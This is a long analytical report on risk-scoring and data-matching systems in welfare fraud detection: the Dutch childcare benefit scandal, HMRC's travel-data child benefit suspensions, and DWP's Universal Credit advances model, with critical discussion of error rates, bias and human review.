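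Another indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. According to the ministry, staff included it partly because of a fraud by Bulgarian nationals that was in the news in 2013. They also thought people without Dutch nationality had more trouble with the forms and made more mistakes. If that was true, help with the forms would have been a better response than extra checks. Toeslagen later offered more help, including in other languages. As the model received more examples of correct claims from non-Dutch parents, the indicator lost most of its predictive value. Toeslagen dropped it for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for housing benefit after April 2019.

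*Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a 2022 government analysis, found that 23 percent of flagged childcare claimants had a partner, compared with 86 percent of all claimants. It also found that most of the people flagged would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group if they had scored differently on any single indicator, so removing nationality alone would have changed few of the flags. Another indicator, based on age and citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect.

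The training examples were labeled using officials' decisions, so if Toeslagen had lost a parent's documents and cut her benefit, her claim could be recorded as an example of an error. Including a random sample of claims made the training data less dependent on the model's earlier selections, but officials judged those claims too.

### What the officials saw and did

The officials who received the flagged claims knew neither the score nor the reason for the flag. They checked each claim against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong.

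Withholding the score from officials may have had an advantage, because they couldn't defer to a number they hadn't seen. But they also couldn't see that nationality had contributed to a flag, or explain to a parent what had prompted the check. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked which information was wrong or which evidence was missing often got no answer.

Accounts differ on what happened to payments during the check. Amnesty International says that a flag immediately led to benefits being suspended. According to the ministry, people already receiving the benefit kept their old amount and waited only for any increase they had requested. New applicants received nothing until the check was over, which sometimes took several months.

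Toeslagen published the results of 26,054 childcare flags in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Officials stopped the benefit in 39 percent of cases, lowered it in 24 percent, left it unchanged in 30 percent and raised it in 7 percent. More than half of the reductions, including stopped benefits, were above €5,000. One in ten of the people flagged later received the "intent or gross negligence" label.

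Officials often stopped a benefit because the parent hadn't supplied papers, so these figures don't show that the system had a precision of 63 percent, which would be good for a system of this kind. In the 2024 study, staff looked at 100 childcare cases in which an official had stopped the benefit after a flag. The office had written to 92 of these parents asking for information, and 88 of them had not replied in full. It sent a reminder to only 6 of the 88, although the law required a reminder, and time to answer it, before the benefit could stop. Some teams sent the reminder and stopped the money at the same time.

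The ministry has acknowledged that Toeslagen wrongly reduced benefits when parents did not send documents or when its own staff did not record them properly. Officials did look at the files, but in many of these cases they had established only that the file was incomplete.

Few parents contested the result. The 26,054 flags led to 1,619 formal objections and 206 appeals to a court. But in the sample for the 2024 study, officials granted 46 of the 67 objections and requests for revision from childcare claimants whom the model had flagged.

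### Investigations that began with people

Some of the worst treatment came from fraud investigations that officials started themselves. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to look for childcare agencies that helped clients commit fraud. One of its targets was Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. A judge had found no fraud there in 2012, and visits to sixteen of its childminders in November 2013 produced no evidence either. In April 2014 the authority nevertheless classified 317 of Dadim's clients as fraudsters.

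Almost all of these parents had dual citizenship. The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, so its citizenship indicator could not have raised their scores.

The team investigated about 630 other agencies. It often assumed that 80 percent of an agency's clients were fraudulent and 20 percent innocent, though the authority had no quantitative evidence for this. This approach harmed an estimated 2,200 families. The authority referred only 200 people for prosecution, which led to 15 convictions and 8 settlements.

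Officials also searched their databases by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they retrieved data on all 6,074 Ghanaian nationals who had claimed childcare benefit, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision by the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to fine the finance minister. These searches included people who were also Dutch. The authority found no evidence in the search records that nationality helped to detect organized fraud.

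The decision imposed fines totaling €2.75 million for three violations. Toeslagen had kept unnecessary records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used nationality in the risk model, and used nationality in its searches for organized fraud. The authority judged the last two to be discriminatory as well as unlawful. On the model, it reasoned that knowing only whether somebody was Dutch did not establish whether they were entitled to the benefit, since many foreign residents are. Toeslagen could have used a more exact indicator that also considered residence rights. The minister accepted the findings. The investigation had taken longer than planned, partly because the tax office had misled the authority several times, according to the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, in Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

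The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), where staff recorded suspected and proven fraud. Between November 2013 and February 2020 it held entries on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses. People could be listed on an unconfirmed suspicion, and some entries included nationality or health details. Staff consulted the list when they built risk models and when they decided on penalties for people with debts. In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over the blacklist. Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's timeline of privacy fines, lists the reasons, including the lack of a legal basis, incorrect data and poor security.

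The blacklist and the model both marked people as risks, but a high score from the model did not usually put someone on the blacklist. In the sample for the 2024 study, Toeslagen had added 28 of 1,200 people to the blacklist within a year of checking a claim that the model had flagged, compared with 34 of 1,200 for claims it had selected in other ways.

### How much of the harm came from the model

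Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) put the algorithm at the center of the scandal. It described racial profiling as "baked into the design" and said that the authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents as a result. Amnesty's full report is more careful. It calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not argue that all the harm was related to it.

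The other reading is that the model sent claims into a harsh system that would have ruined many of these families without it. The dates give this some support. In 2009, four years before Toeslagen had a model, investigators raided a childminding agency whose clients had not paid their own share of the costs, and Toeslagen made the parents repay the benefit. In 2010 parliament asked the government to recover such money from fraudulent agencies and spare parents who had acted in good faith. The responsible minister replied that the law did not allow this.

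The model flagged 20,022 childcare claimants between 2014 and 2019, and the government later recognized 4,451 of them as victims of the scandal, some provisionally. By June 2021 the government had already compensated 19,000 parents, so the model had flagged at most about 23 percent of the recognized victims in those years, and the share falls with every parent recognized since. Flags from 2013, for which the records are incomplete, would add some victims to the count, but some of the 4,451 may have been harmed by a different check.

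It is harder to tell whether the model made things worse for the people it flagged. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, staff compared 600 childcare claims that the model had flagged with 600 that the office had checked because the benefit was large. Two professors reviewed the design and results.

| | Flagged by the model | Checked because of a large benefit |
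|---|---|---|
| Office asked for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Parent did not reply in full | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Office then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Office telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Official marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Government later recognized the parent as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

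The last row leaves out 100 claims in each group that staff had chosen because the parent was already a recognized victim. Toeslagen concluded that there was no sign that officials treated parents more harshly after the model flagged them. This seems right about the steps officials took, except that they more often marked flagged parents for manual checks of every later claim or change. These checks seldom led to new requests for evidence. Officials treated both groups poorly, and parents the model had not flagged were even less likely to get a reminder.

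Staff picked equal numbers of stopped, lowered, unchanged and raised benefits for each group, so the comparison doesn't show whether benefits were more likely to be stopped after a flag from the model. Nor does it show who should have been under review. The staff deliberately did not judge whether the model had been right to flag a claim or whether the official had decided it correctly.

One of two parliamentary inquiries concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and that the affair violated basic principles of the rule of law. Amnesty International relied on this inquiry for much of its account of the harsh policies: the tough approach from 2011 that left little room for individual circumstances, the €3,000 rule, and the pressure on the tax authority to recover enough money to fund its own fraud detection. These policies could harm a parent whether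 or not the model had flagged her claim.

In February 2024 a second committee, which had examined fraud policy more widely, found that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and no correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigmatization. It also found that Toeslagen had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud, although it had designed the model to find mistakes.

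The evidence suggests that the law and its enforcement determined how large the debts were, while the model helped determine who faced them. If Toeslagen had switched the model off in 2014 and kept its rules, officials would have checked other families and left many of them with equally large debts. Those families might not have been much richer than those the model selected, since choosing claims by benefit size also tends to pick out people on low incomes. If Toeslagen had kept the model and reclaimed only actual overpayments, single parents and people without Dutch nationality would still have faced more checks and delays than others. That would have been discriminatory, but it would probably have bankrupted far fewer people.

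### Resignation and compensation

Officials and politicians had warnings well before the scandal became public. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 of the families in the Dadim case as disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. The same year Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, reported that the benefits office was acting unlawfully, but the office did not change its policy. Journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw brought the case to wide attention in September 2018.

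After the first parliamentary inquiry, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. The cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021, two months before a scheduled general election.

The number of victims depends on the definition. An estimated 26,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud. The government also compensates parents who lost their benefit under the strict rules, some for only a small administrative mistake. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, though not all would qualify. By then the government had paid at least €570 million to 19,000 parents. Amnesty International reported that the complex procedure, changing political demands and poor cooperation between authorities were slowing compensation, and that some parents would have to wait years.

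Parents can get compensation for harm that followed a flag from the model, but there was no separate payment for having been flagged. Amnesty International had called for one, arguing that a flat sum for financial harm does not address the discrimination. In December 2024 Toeslagen still described such a payment as an open question, to be decided in light of its study and the earlier investigations.

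By 2025 Palmen was the state secretary responsible for benefits and for compensating the parents. In a letter to parliament that May, she wrote that Toeslagen's selection criteria prevent it from choosing certain groups more often than others without an objective explanation (Palmen-Schlangen, 2025). Toeslagen had permanently stopped using the old model in July 2020 and was testing a new one for housing benefit by the end of 2024.

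The tax office, which is now separate from Toeslagen, also still selects cases automatically. In August 2025 the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urgently asked the office to plan a review of its selection tools (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The review was to cover, among other things, the European rules on solely automated decisions. The tax office delivered its plan on December 1, and the authority sent its assessment in February 2026.

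## UK child benefit: payments stopped on the basis of travel records

Between August and October 2025, the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit payments to 23,794 families because airline records suggested they had moved abroad. About 14,400 of the families turned out to be eligible, according to a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). HMRC identified the families by data matching, not machine learning, and says its staff, not software, decided on each suspension. It had tested the method in 2024 with better results, but then changed several steps.

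### How the travel data misled HMRC

Child benefit goes to around 6.9 million families and currently pays £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one. Claimants must live in the UK, with some exceptions, and entitlement ends after eight weeks of living abroad, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16. HMRC therefore relies on families to report when they leave the UK, and it originally estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year to those who don't.

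In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, which runs the UK's borders, about using travel records to find these families. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a review by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, describes the process. HMRC sent the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office compared them with airline data and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

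The UK does not collect border data on people leaving, so the Home Office relied mainly on the passenger details that airlines must submit before a flight. These details show that somebody intended to travel, but not whether they did. A person could appear to have stayed abroad only because there was a record of them leaving and none of them returning, which could happen for several innocent reasons.

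Some people had booked flights but never left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and others who changed their plans for a business trip without cancelling the outward flight. GB News' *Thousands lose payments after being wrongly targeted in major crackdown* reports that a mother missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

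Other people came home by routes the data did not cover. HMRC used only flight records, so a family that flew to France and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear not to have returned. Families in Northern Ireland often fly home to Dublin and drive across the land border, but the Home Office had no data from Dublin Airport.

A few of the travel records belonged to someone else. Tina Pearson, a childminder in East Yorkshire, lost her payments because of a recorded trip to Spain, although she had no passport and had not left the country in three years.

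The Home Office had told HMRC that travel data alone could not establish where a person lived. The data was a reason to ask further questions, and the harm to claimants depended on which questions HMRC asked before it stopped their payments.

### The 2024 pilot

From March to December 2024, HMRC ran a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Before contacting anyone, experienced compliance staff checked records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll system through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that each person had held a job in the UK during or after the supposed absence. This required some judgment, because a payroll record may come from a pension or an international employer and be weak evidence of where the person lives.

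The PAYE check removed 12 percent of the matches. Another 2 percent dropped out because the claimant had died, had stopped receiving the benefit, was already under inquiry or was a government employee posted abroad. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and wrote to ask them for evidence that they lived in the UK.

HMRC found 61 percent of these claimants ineligible, compared with about 50 percent in its other child benefit checks, and saw this as support for suspending payments at the start of an inquiry. But the pilot had stopped payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them, or 39 percent of those whose payments it suspended.

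The pilot's 15 investigators removed 2,600 people from the benefit, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, but the National Audit Office later counted only 2,245 ineligible claimants. The Detail reports that about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, which would account for the difference. HMRC nevertheless used the pilot to forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every pound spent.

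### What changed in the rollout

At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026) said this was to streamline the process. The National Audit Office found that HMRC moved the check because it judged it too complicated for temporary staff to carry out at the start. HMRC had planned to use staff with experience of checking tax credits, but they were not available in time.

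The workshop also approved a new letter for people who had traveled to countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move there remain eligible under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU, and HMRC wanted enough information to identify them. The new letter had 14 pages and more than 70 questions, while the letter for other destinations had six pages. HMRC sent the new letter to everyone who had traveled to these countries, whatever their nationality. It believes these travelers were the majority of those flagged, but it could not extract the number from its data.

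The third change was an accident. The Home Office searched the previous 12 months of travel in the pilot but five years in the rollout. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. It said the match rate had stayed about the same, which is surprising because a longer search should find more absences. The longer window made HMRC more likely to question a parent about a trip taken before the child was born.

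HMRC's internal auditors later found that no single senior official had been responsible for the exercise, and that nobody had formally assessed the risk of moving the PAYE check. HMRC had expected eligible families to face only a small administrative burden. It had not asked its customer service specialists to help with the letters, and it had not tested the long one.

### What staff could check before stopping the money

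HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making to open inquiries, suspend payments or end eligibility. Staff decided on each suspension, following guidance and considering circumstances such as a claimant's request for more time. But HMRC sent its first letter when it suspended the payment, so claimants could not ask for more time or explain anything before then.

Because the PAYE check had been moved to the end, staff had little evidence to weigh against the travel record. The remaining early checks removed only 5 percent of matches, compared with 14 percent for all the early checks in the pilot. HMRC then suspended payment in all 23,794 inquiries. The suspensions need not have resulted from automation bias, since even an official who distrusted the travel data would have had little evidence that the family was still in the country. The Dutch officials who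 stopped benefits over missing documents also acted on incomplete files, but HMRC stopped payments before asking families for the missing information.

HMRC gave claimants a month to reply and asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records from a doctor. Staff then read the evidence claimants sent and decided whether to restore the payments. This review was more substantial, but families went without the benefit while they waited for it.

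### How HMRC found out

HMRC opened a few hundred inquiries a week in August and early September, then quickly increased the number. By mid-October, it knew from the rising number of calls from claimants that something was wrong. It opened 5,240 inquiries in the week beginning October 20, more than in any other week. HMRC tracked losses prevented and the number of ineligible claims, but had no target or direct measure for how it treated claimants. The total number of complaints about child benefit had not risen.

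The Detail and The Guardian were reporting on the suspensions by then. At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening inquiries and began running a simpler PAYE check on the cases it had already opened. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments as a result. It also let claimants confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, and gave everyone four more weeks to reply. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, said HMRC had been "cavalier with people's finances", and Marks apologized.

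HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long the average family waited for its payments to resume. It had completed 76 percent of the inquiries into eligible families by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December. That left roughly 1,000 eligible families with open cases at least two months after their payments stopped.

### How many families were eligible

Marks reported on July 27, 2026, that HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and about 9,300 ineligible (39 percent of closed cases), with about 100 cases still open.

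In its press release, the National Audit Office gave a much lower figure, saying that HMRC had suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants. This appears to count only the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible after an inquiry, and not the 5,327 whom it cleared with the later PAYE check, although HMRC had suspended their payments too. Together the two groups make up 14,156 people, or 59 percent of the total, a percentage the press release gives in a note.

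The two sources also differ on how many people were ineligible. In April, the National Audit Office counted 9,010 and HMRC about 9,500. The auditors had treated 507 cases as undecided because the claimants had asked HMRC to reconsider. Adding these to the auditors' count gives 9,517.

These figures suggest that moving the PAYE check was not the main cause of the wrongful suspensions, although it received most of the blame. The later check cleared 5,327 people, about 38 percent of the eligible families. An earlier check would probably have cleared a larger share, because some people with jobs had already proved their eligibility before HMRC ran the later one, and experienced staff might have cleared others. Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC could not fully separate the people cleared through PAYE from those who had supplied evidence. But a payroll check can't help parents who are self-employed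 or have no job. HMRC would have stopped payments to many eligible families even if it had kept the pilot's procedure, because that procedure also suspended payments before asking families about their eligibility.

In Northern Ireland, HMRC opened 826 inquiries and found that 744 of the claimants, or 90 percent, were eligible. The problem first came to light there, but these families make up only about 5 percent of all those whose payments were wrongly suspended. At a January hearing, recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), senior HMRC official Jonathan Athow suggested that the pilot had missed the problem because it included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. But if the error rate in those cases was similar, more than 120 of the claimants were eligible, which would have been hard to miss if anyone had broken the results down by region.

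### People who did not reply

The share of people HMRC reported as ineligible changed greatly over the winter. The table uses the monthly figures from Marks's letter. The last column is a share of closed cases only.

| End of month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
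| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

HMRC tended to close eligible people's cases first, because they telephoned or sent documents, or because HMRC found them on a payroll. People who had moved abroad had little reason to reply, and HMRC could not close their cases until the extended deadline had passed. Its procedure was then to end the benefit of anyone who had not answered. In January and February, HMRC closed about 9,500 cases and found roughly 90 percent of these claimants ineligible. The overall share of claimants found ineligible then fell from 41 to 39 percent, largely because some claimants successfully asked HMRC to reconsider.

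The 8 percent figure from December came mostly from people who had answered HMRC, so it was not a good estimate of how many flags were correct. On January 13, Marks warned the Treasury Committee that the final share was likely to be between 30 and 50 percent. He said about 5,600 inquiries were still open because the claimants had not responded to calls or letters, and HMRC treated them as having left the country.

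Some of his other figures that day were wrong. He said HMRC had confirmed 71 percent of the suspended claimants as eligible by the end of December, but the corrected share was about 54 percent. HMRC had mistakenly counted people it had assessed but never opened an inquiry into, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter Marks sent in March. His count of 5,600 open cases came from the same faulty data, and the corrected number was 10,000.

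HMRC's monthly figures don't separate people whose evidence it rejected from people who sent nothing. But HMRC found only about 1,000 people ineligible by the end of December and another 8,600 in the next two months, so most people in the final total probably did not reply.

A failure to reply is better evidence here than in Michigan, where the unemployment agency treated an unreturned questionnaire as proof of fraud. A family that has emigrated probably won't see a letter sent to its old address, while a family still in the UK has a strong reason to call when its payments stop. But some eligible people don't reply because they are ill or can't assemble the documents in time, and one advice group told HMRC that the department's letters could take weeks to arrive. If one in ten of the 8,600 were still living in the UK, about 860 eligible families would have lost their benefit, and the share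 of correct flags would be closer to 36 percent than 39.

The count may also be too high, because some of the 14,400 may have been living abroad. HMRC accepted some people's word over the telephone, which Marks described to the committee as a "very high-trust model". HMRC also told the National Audit Office that the later PAYE check was less rigorous than the pilot's and favored the claimant. HMRC believes the telephone process explains why the rollout found a smaller share of ineligible people than the pilot. Counting people removed by the PAYE check in both, the share was 38 percent in the rollout and 54 percent in the pilot.

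The 39 percent is therefore the share of people whose benefit HMRC ended, which may differ from the system's precision. HMRC could estimate the difference by finding out where a random sample of each group had lived.

### Savings and compensation

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million before costs. That is roughly £6,300 for each of about 9,500 ineligible claims, or more than two and a half years of child benefit for two children, so the estimate seems to include future payments that HMRC expects it would otherwise have made. If HMRC wrongly ended a family's benefit because they did not reply, the payments they lost would also count as savings.

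The total was less than half of the £128 million HMRC had first expected for the year, partly because it stopped opening new cases. HMRC also needed extra staff time to repair the damage and handled over 22,500 calls from the claimants it had flagged.

Eligible families received their missing payments in full. To get compensation too, they had to show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63. HMRC has cited the low number of complaints and compensation payments as a sign of how claimants experienced the exercise. This is weak evidence, because many people may not have known they could ask for compensation, or may have thought it not worth the trouble after answering 70 questions.

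### The redesign of March 2026

HMRC resumed inquiries in March 2026, at first opening only 50 a week. It now writes to claimants before stopping any money and gives them a month to reply. If they don't, it suspends the payments and allows another month before making a final decision. A wrongly flagged family that replies in time should therefore have to do some paperwork but lose no income.

HMRC also moved the PAYE check back to the start and began using ferry and Channel Tunnel records. It no longer flags people in Northern Ireland who traveled to Ireland, or parents whose child was born after the supposed absence. Claimants now have to provide two kinds of evidence instead of four, and they have been able to submit it online since April. These changes address most of the known errors, but the PAYE check still misses people who are self-employed or living on benefits. The Detail reports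 that these two groups make up most cases.

By July 27, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 inquiries under the new process and closed about 650. It found almost half of the people in the closed cases ineligible. Marks compared this favorably with 39 percent in the first rollout, but the earlier figure covers nearly all of that rollout's cases, while the new one covers only about a sixth. The new figure could change as much as the first rollout's figures did between December and February, and it will probably rise if people who don't reply are again the last to have their cases closed. If it ends up at one half, half of the inquiries will still have been into families entitled to the money.

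Marks argues that HMRC has to continue the travel checks because unreported moves abroad are a leading cause of the £270 million it loses each year to child benefit error and fraud, about 2 percent of spending. The National Audit Office agrees that HMRC should not abandon them. HMRC has also argued that the alternative is to ask all claimants to confirm their eligibility periodically, while the travel checks would involve less than 1 percent of them. This argument is reasonable when a flag leads to a letter, but it was much weaker in 2025, because a flag then led to an immediate loss of income that periodic confirmation would not necessarily have caused.

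HMRC has shared its experience with the Department for Work and Pensions, which already uses risk-scoring models and is considering using travel data for its own benefits. HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast for the five years to 2030. To make up some of the difference, Marks has proposed searching a longer period of travel records, this time with a safeguard to exclude absences from before the family's claim.

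## UK welfare fraud models: reviewers who are not told the risk score

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits in Great Britain, uses several tools to decide which claims to check. One of them, a risk-scoring tool for housing benefit that did not use machine learning, performed much worse in practice than in its pilot. In the pilot, 64 percent of the claims it rated as high risk were wrong. DWP then rolled it out nationally and had local councils ask the people it flagged for evidence. According to figures the Guardian published in June 2024, only about a third of the claims flagged over three years were wrong, and councils investigated more than 200,000 people whose claims were legitimate. HMRC's travel checks also did worse after their pilot, so one good early result is weak evidence of how a tool will perform later.

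DWP continuously monitors a newer tool, a machine-learning model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay.

### The advances model

New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. They can ask for a repayable advance of up to the full amount. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

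Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, traces the model to a 2020 report by the National Audit Office. DWP had begun letting people apply for advances online, and in the first year and a half it received 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests, worth between £98 million and £147 million. It introduced several new controls. The model has been one of them since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

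The model uses the details of a claim to estimate the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or refuses the advance before any money goes out. A refusal doesn't decide the person's Universal Credit claim, and they can ask for another advance. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests, according to its public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

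### Review without the score

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) doesn't show reviewers a risk score or tell them that the model made the referral. It also sends them a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment, describes mixing these requests with the model's referrals as a safeguard against human bias.

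As in the Dutch childcare checks, hiding the score should reduce automation bias. But if every referral comes from a model, staff may learn to treat the referral itself as a sign of fraud. Because some referrals come from the control group instead, staff have a reason to judge each request on its own evidence.

The strength of that reason depends on the proportion of low-risk requests in the mix. If only one referral in fifty were a low-risk control, a reviewer could assume that every request was high risk and rarely be wrong. DWP has withheld the number of requests the model refers.

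Hiding the score also does not change how staff judge the evidence. The model was trained on earlier decisions about advances. If staff tended to distrust certain kinds of documents or living arrangements, the model may have learned to flag them, and today's reviewers may distrust them for the same reasons without knowing that they contributed to the flag.

### What the control group can measure

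When staff can't tell flagged requests from randomly selected ones, a difference in refusal rates should come from the requests, not from staff's trust in the model. The Department for Work and Pensions compared the two refusal rates and concluded that the model was 2.9 times as effective as random selection at finding fraud.

DWP says the random sample combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which is ambiguous. If half of the sample was requests the model had flagged as high-risk, the model could have been at most twice as effective as the sample, even if staff had refused none of the low-risk requests. A ratio of 2.9 is possible only if DWP weighted the results to represent all requests, or drew the same percentage from each group. In that case, and if the model flags a small share of requests, staff refuse low-risk requests about a third as often as high-risk ones.

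The ratio doesn't show what share of flags are right. If staff refuse 2 percent of ordinary requests, a model that is 2.9 times as effective has an apparent precision of 5.8 percent. If they refuse 10 percent, its apparent precision is 29 percent. DWP has not published the refusal rate for ordinary requests or the model's precision.

DWP's estimates of its losses allow a rough guess at how often the model's flags are wrong. It put fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 at between zero and £60 million, or at most 7.5 percent of the money paid. If staff refused 7.5 percent of ordinary requests, and the model was "three times better" than chance, they would refuse about 22 percent of flagged requests. Nearly four in five flags would then fall on people whose requests staff approved. The true refusal rate could be higher, because the estimate concerns money, not requests, and DWP's controls had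 already stopped some fraud before payment.

All these percentages also depend on the reviewers being right. DWP counts a flag as correct if the reviewer refused the advance. Random mistakes by reviewers tend to make the model look less effective than it is, because they add refusals to both groups. Mistakes that follow the same pattern as the model's flags have the opposite effect.

Suppose that 3 percent of requests are fraudulent, both among those the model flags and in a random sample. Staff catch 90 percent of the fraudulent requests in each group. They also wrongly refuse 2 percent of the legitimate requests in the random sample and 12 percent of the legitimate flagged ones, because the model tends to flag people who have trouble proving who they are. Staff would then refuse 14.3 percent of flagged requests and 4.6 percent of the sample. The model would appear to be 3.1 times as effective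 as chance without having found any extra fraud.

There is no evidence that this has happened, but the published comparison could not rule it out. To find out, DWP would need to investigate some of the refused and approved requests more thoroughly, using evidence that the first reviewer didn't have. DWP has no formal program of random inquiries to measure the exact share of advances that are fraudulent, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a DWP letter.

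### Who gets referred

For the fairness assessment, DWP compared how often the model referred requests from different groups and how often staff then refused them. In the table, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group, and 2 means twice the rate.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Refused after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
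| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results are worst for older claimants. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to refuse the older group's flagged requests. For example, if staff refused 20 percent of the flagged requests from the younger group, they would have refused about 12 percent of those from the older group. This pattern of higher referral rates and lower refusal rates begins at age 45. Trendall says it begins at 35, but people aged 35 to 44 are the comparison group.

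The figure of 49 for people aged 66 and over should be read with caution. They made up only 0.1 percent of the requests, since people that age can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from tax credits. DWP also says that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a request in the name of a 70-year-old may come from someone else. This could explain some of the extra referrals, but staff refused these requests less than a quarter as often as those from the comparison group.

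The National Audit Office described both older claimants and non-UK nationals as over-referred, but the refusal rates support this description better for older claimants. The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but staff refused almost the same share of referred requests from both groups. By this measure, a flag on a non-UK national was about as reliable as one on a UK national.

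Equal refusal rates don't show whether the model treats non-UK nationals fairly. If reviewers were more suspicious of foreign documents, they could refuse enough legitimate requests to make weak flags on non-UK nationals look as reliable as flags on UK nationals. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, non-UK nationals with legitimate requests would still face more than twice as many checks. The National Audit Office noted in its press release on the findings, *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, that members of the over-referred groups were more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence.

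DWP judged the model's result for couples too leniently. It called the result "good" because the model referred couples less often than single claimants and staff also refused them less often. But the model referred couples 83 percent as often as single claimants, while its flags on couples were only 24 percent as likely to end in refusal, so they were far less reliable. DWP mainly checked whether the referral and refusal rates differed in the same direction, and so missed a gap larger than the one it found for people aged 55 to 65.

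The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

### What DWP could not test

DWP tested only one of the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects, which was age. It had too little data on the other eight, which include race, religion, sex, disability and marriage. Claimants can decline to answer equality questions, and fewer than 70 percent of those the model rated as high risk had given usable answers. DWP therefore also could not examine combinations of characteristics, such as age and sex.

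It presented nationality, illness and living as a couple as separate, unprotected characteristics, and warned against treating them as substitutes for protected ones. This is reasonable for couples, who need not be married, and for illnesses that are not disabilities, but doubtful for nationality, which the Equality Act 2010 includes in its definition of race.

DWP had drawn broader conclusions from an earlier internal analysis, which the legal charity Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis covered age, disability, marital status and nationality, and found statistically significant disparities for all four. DWP said at the time that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

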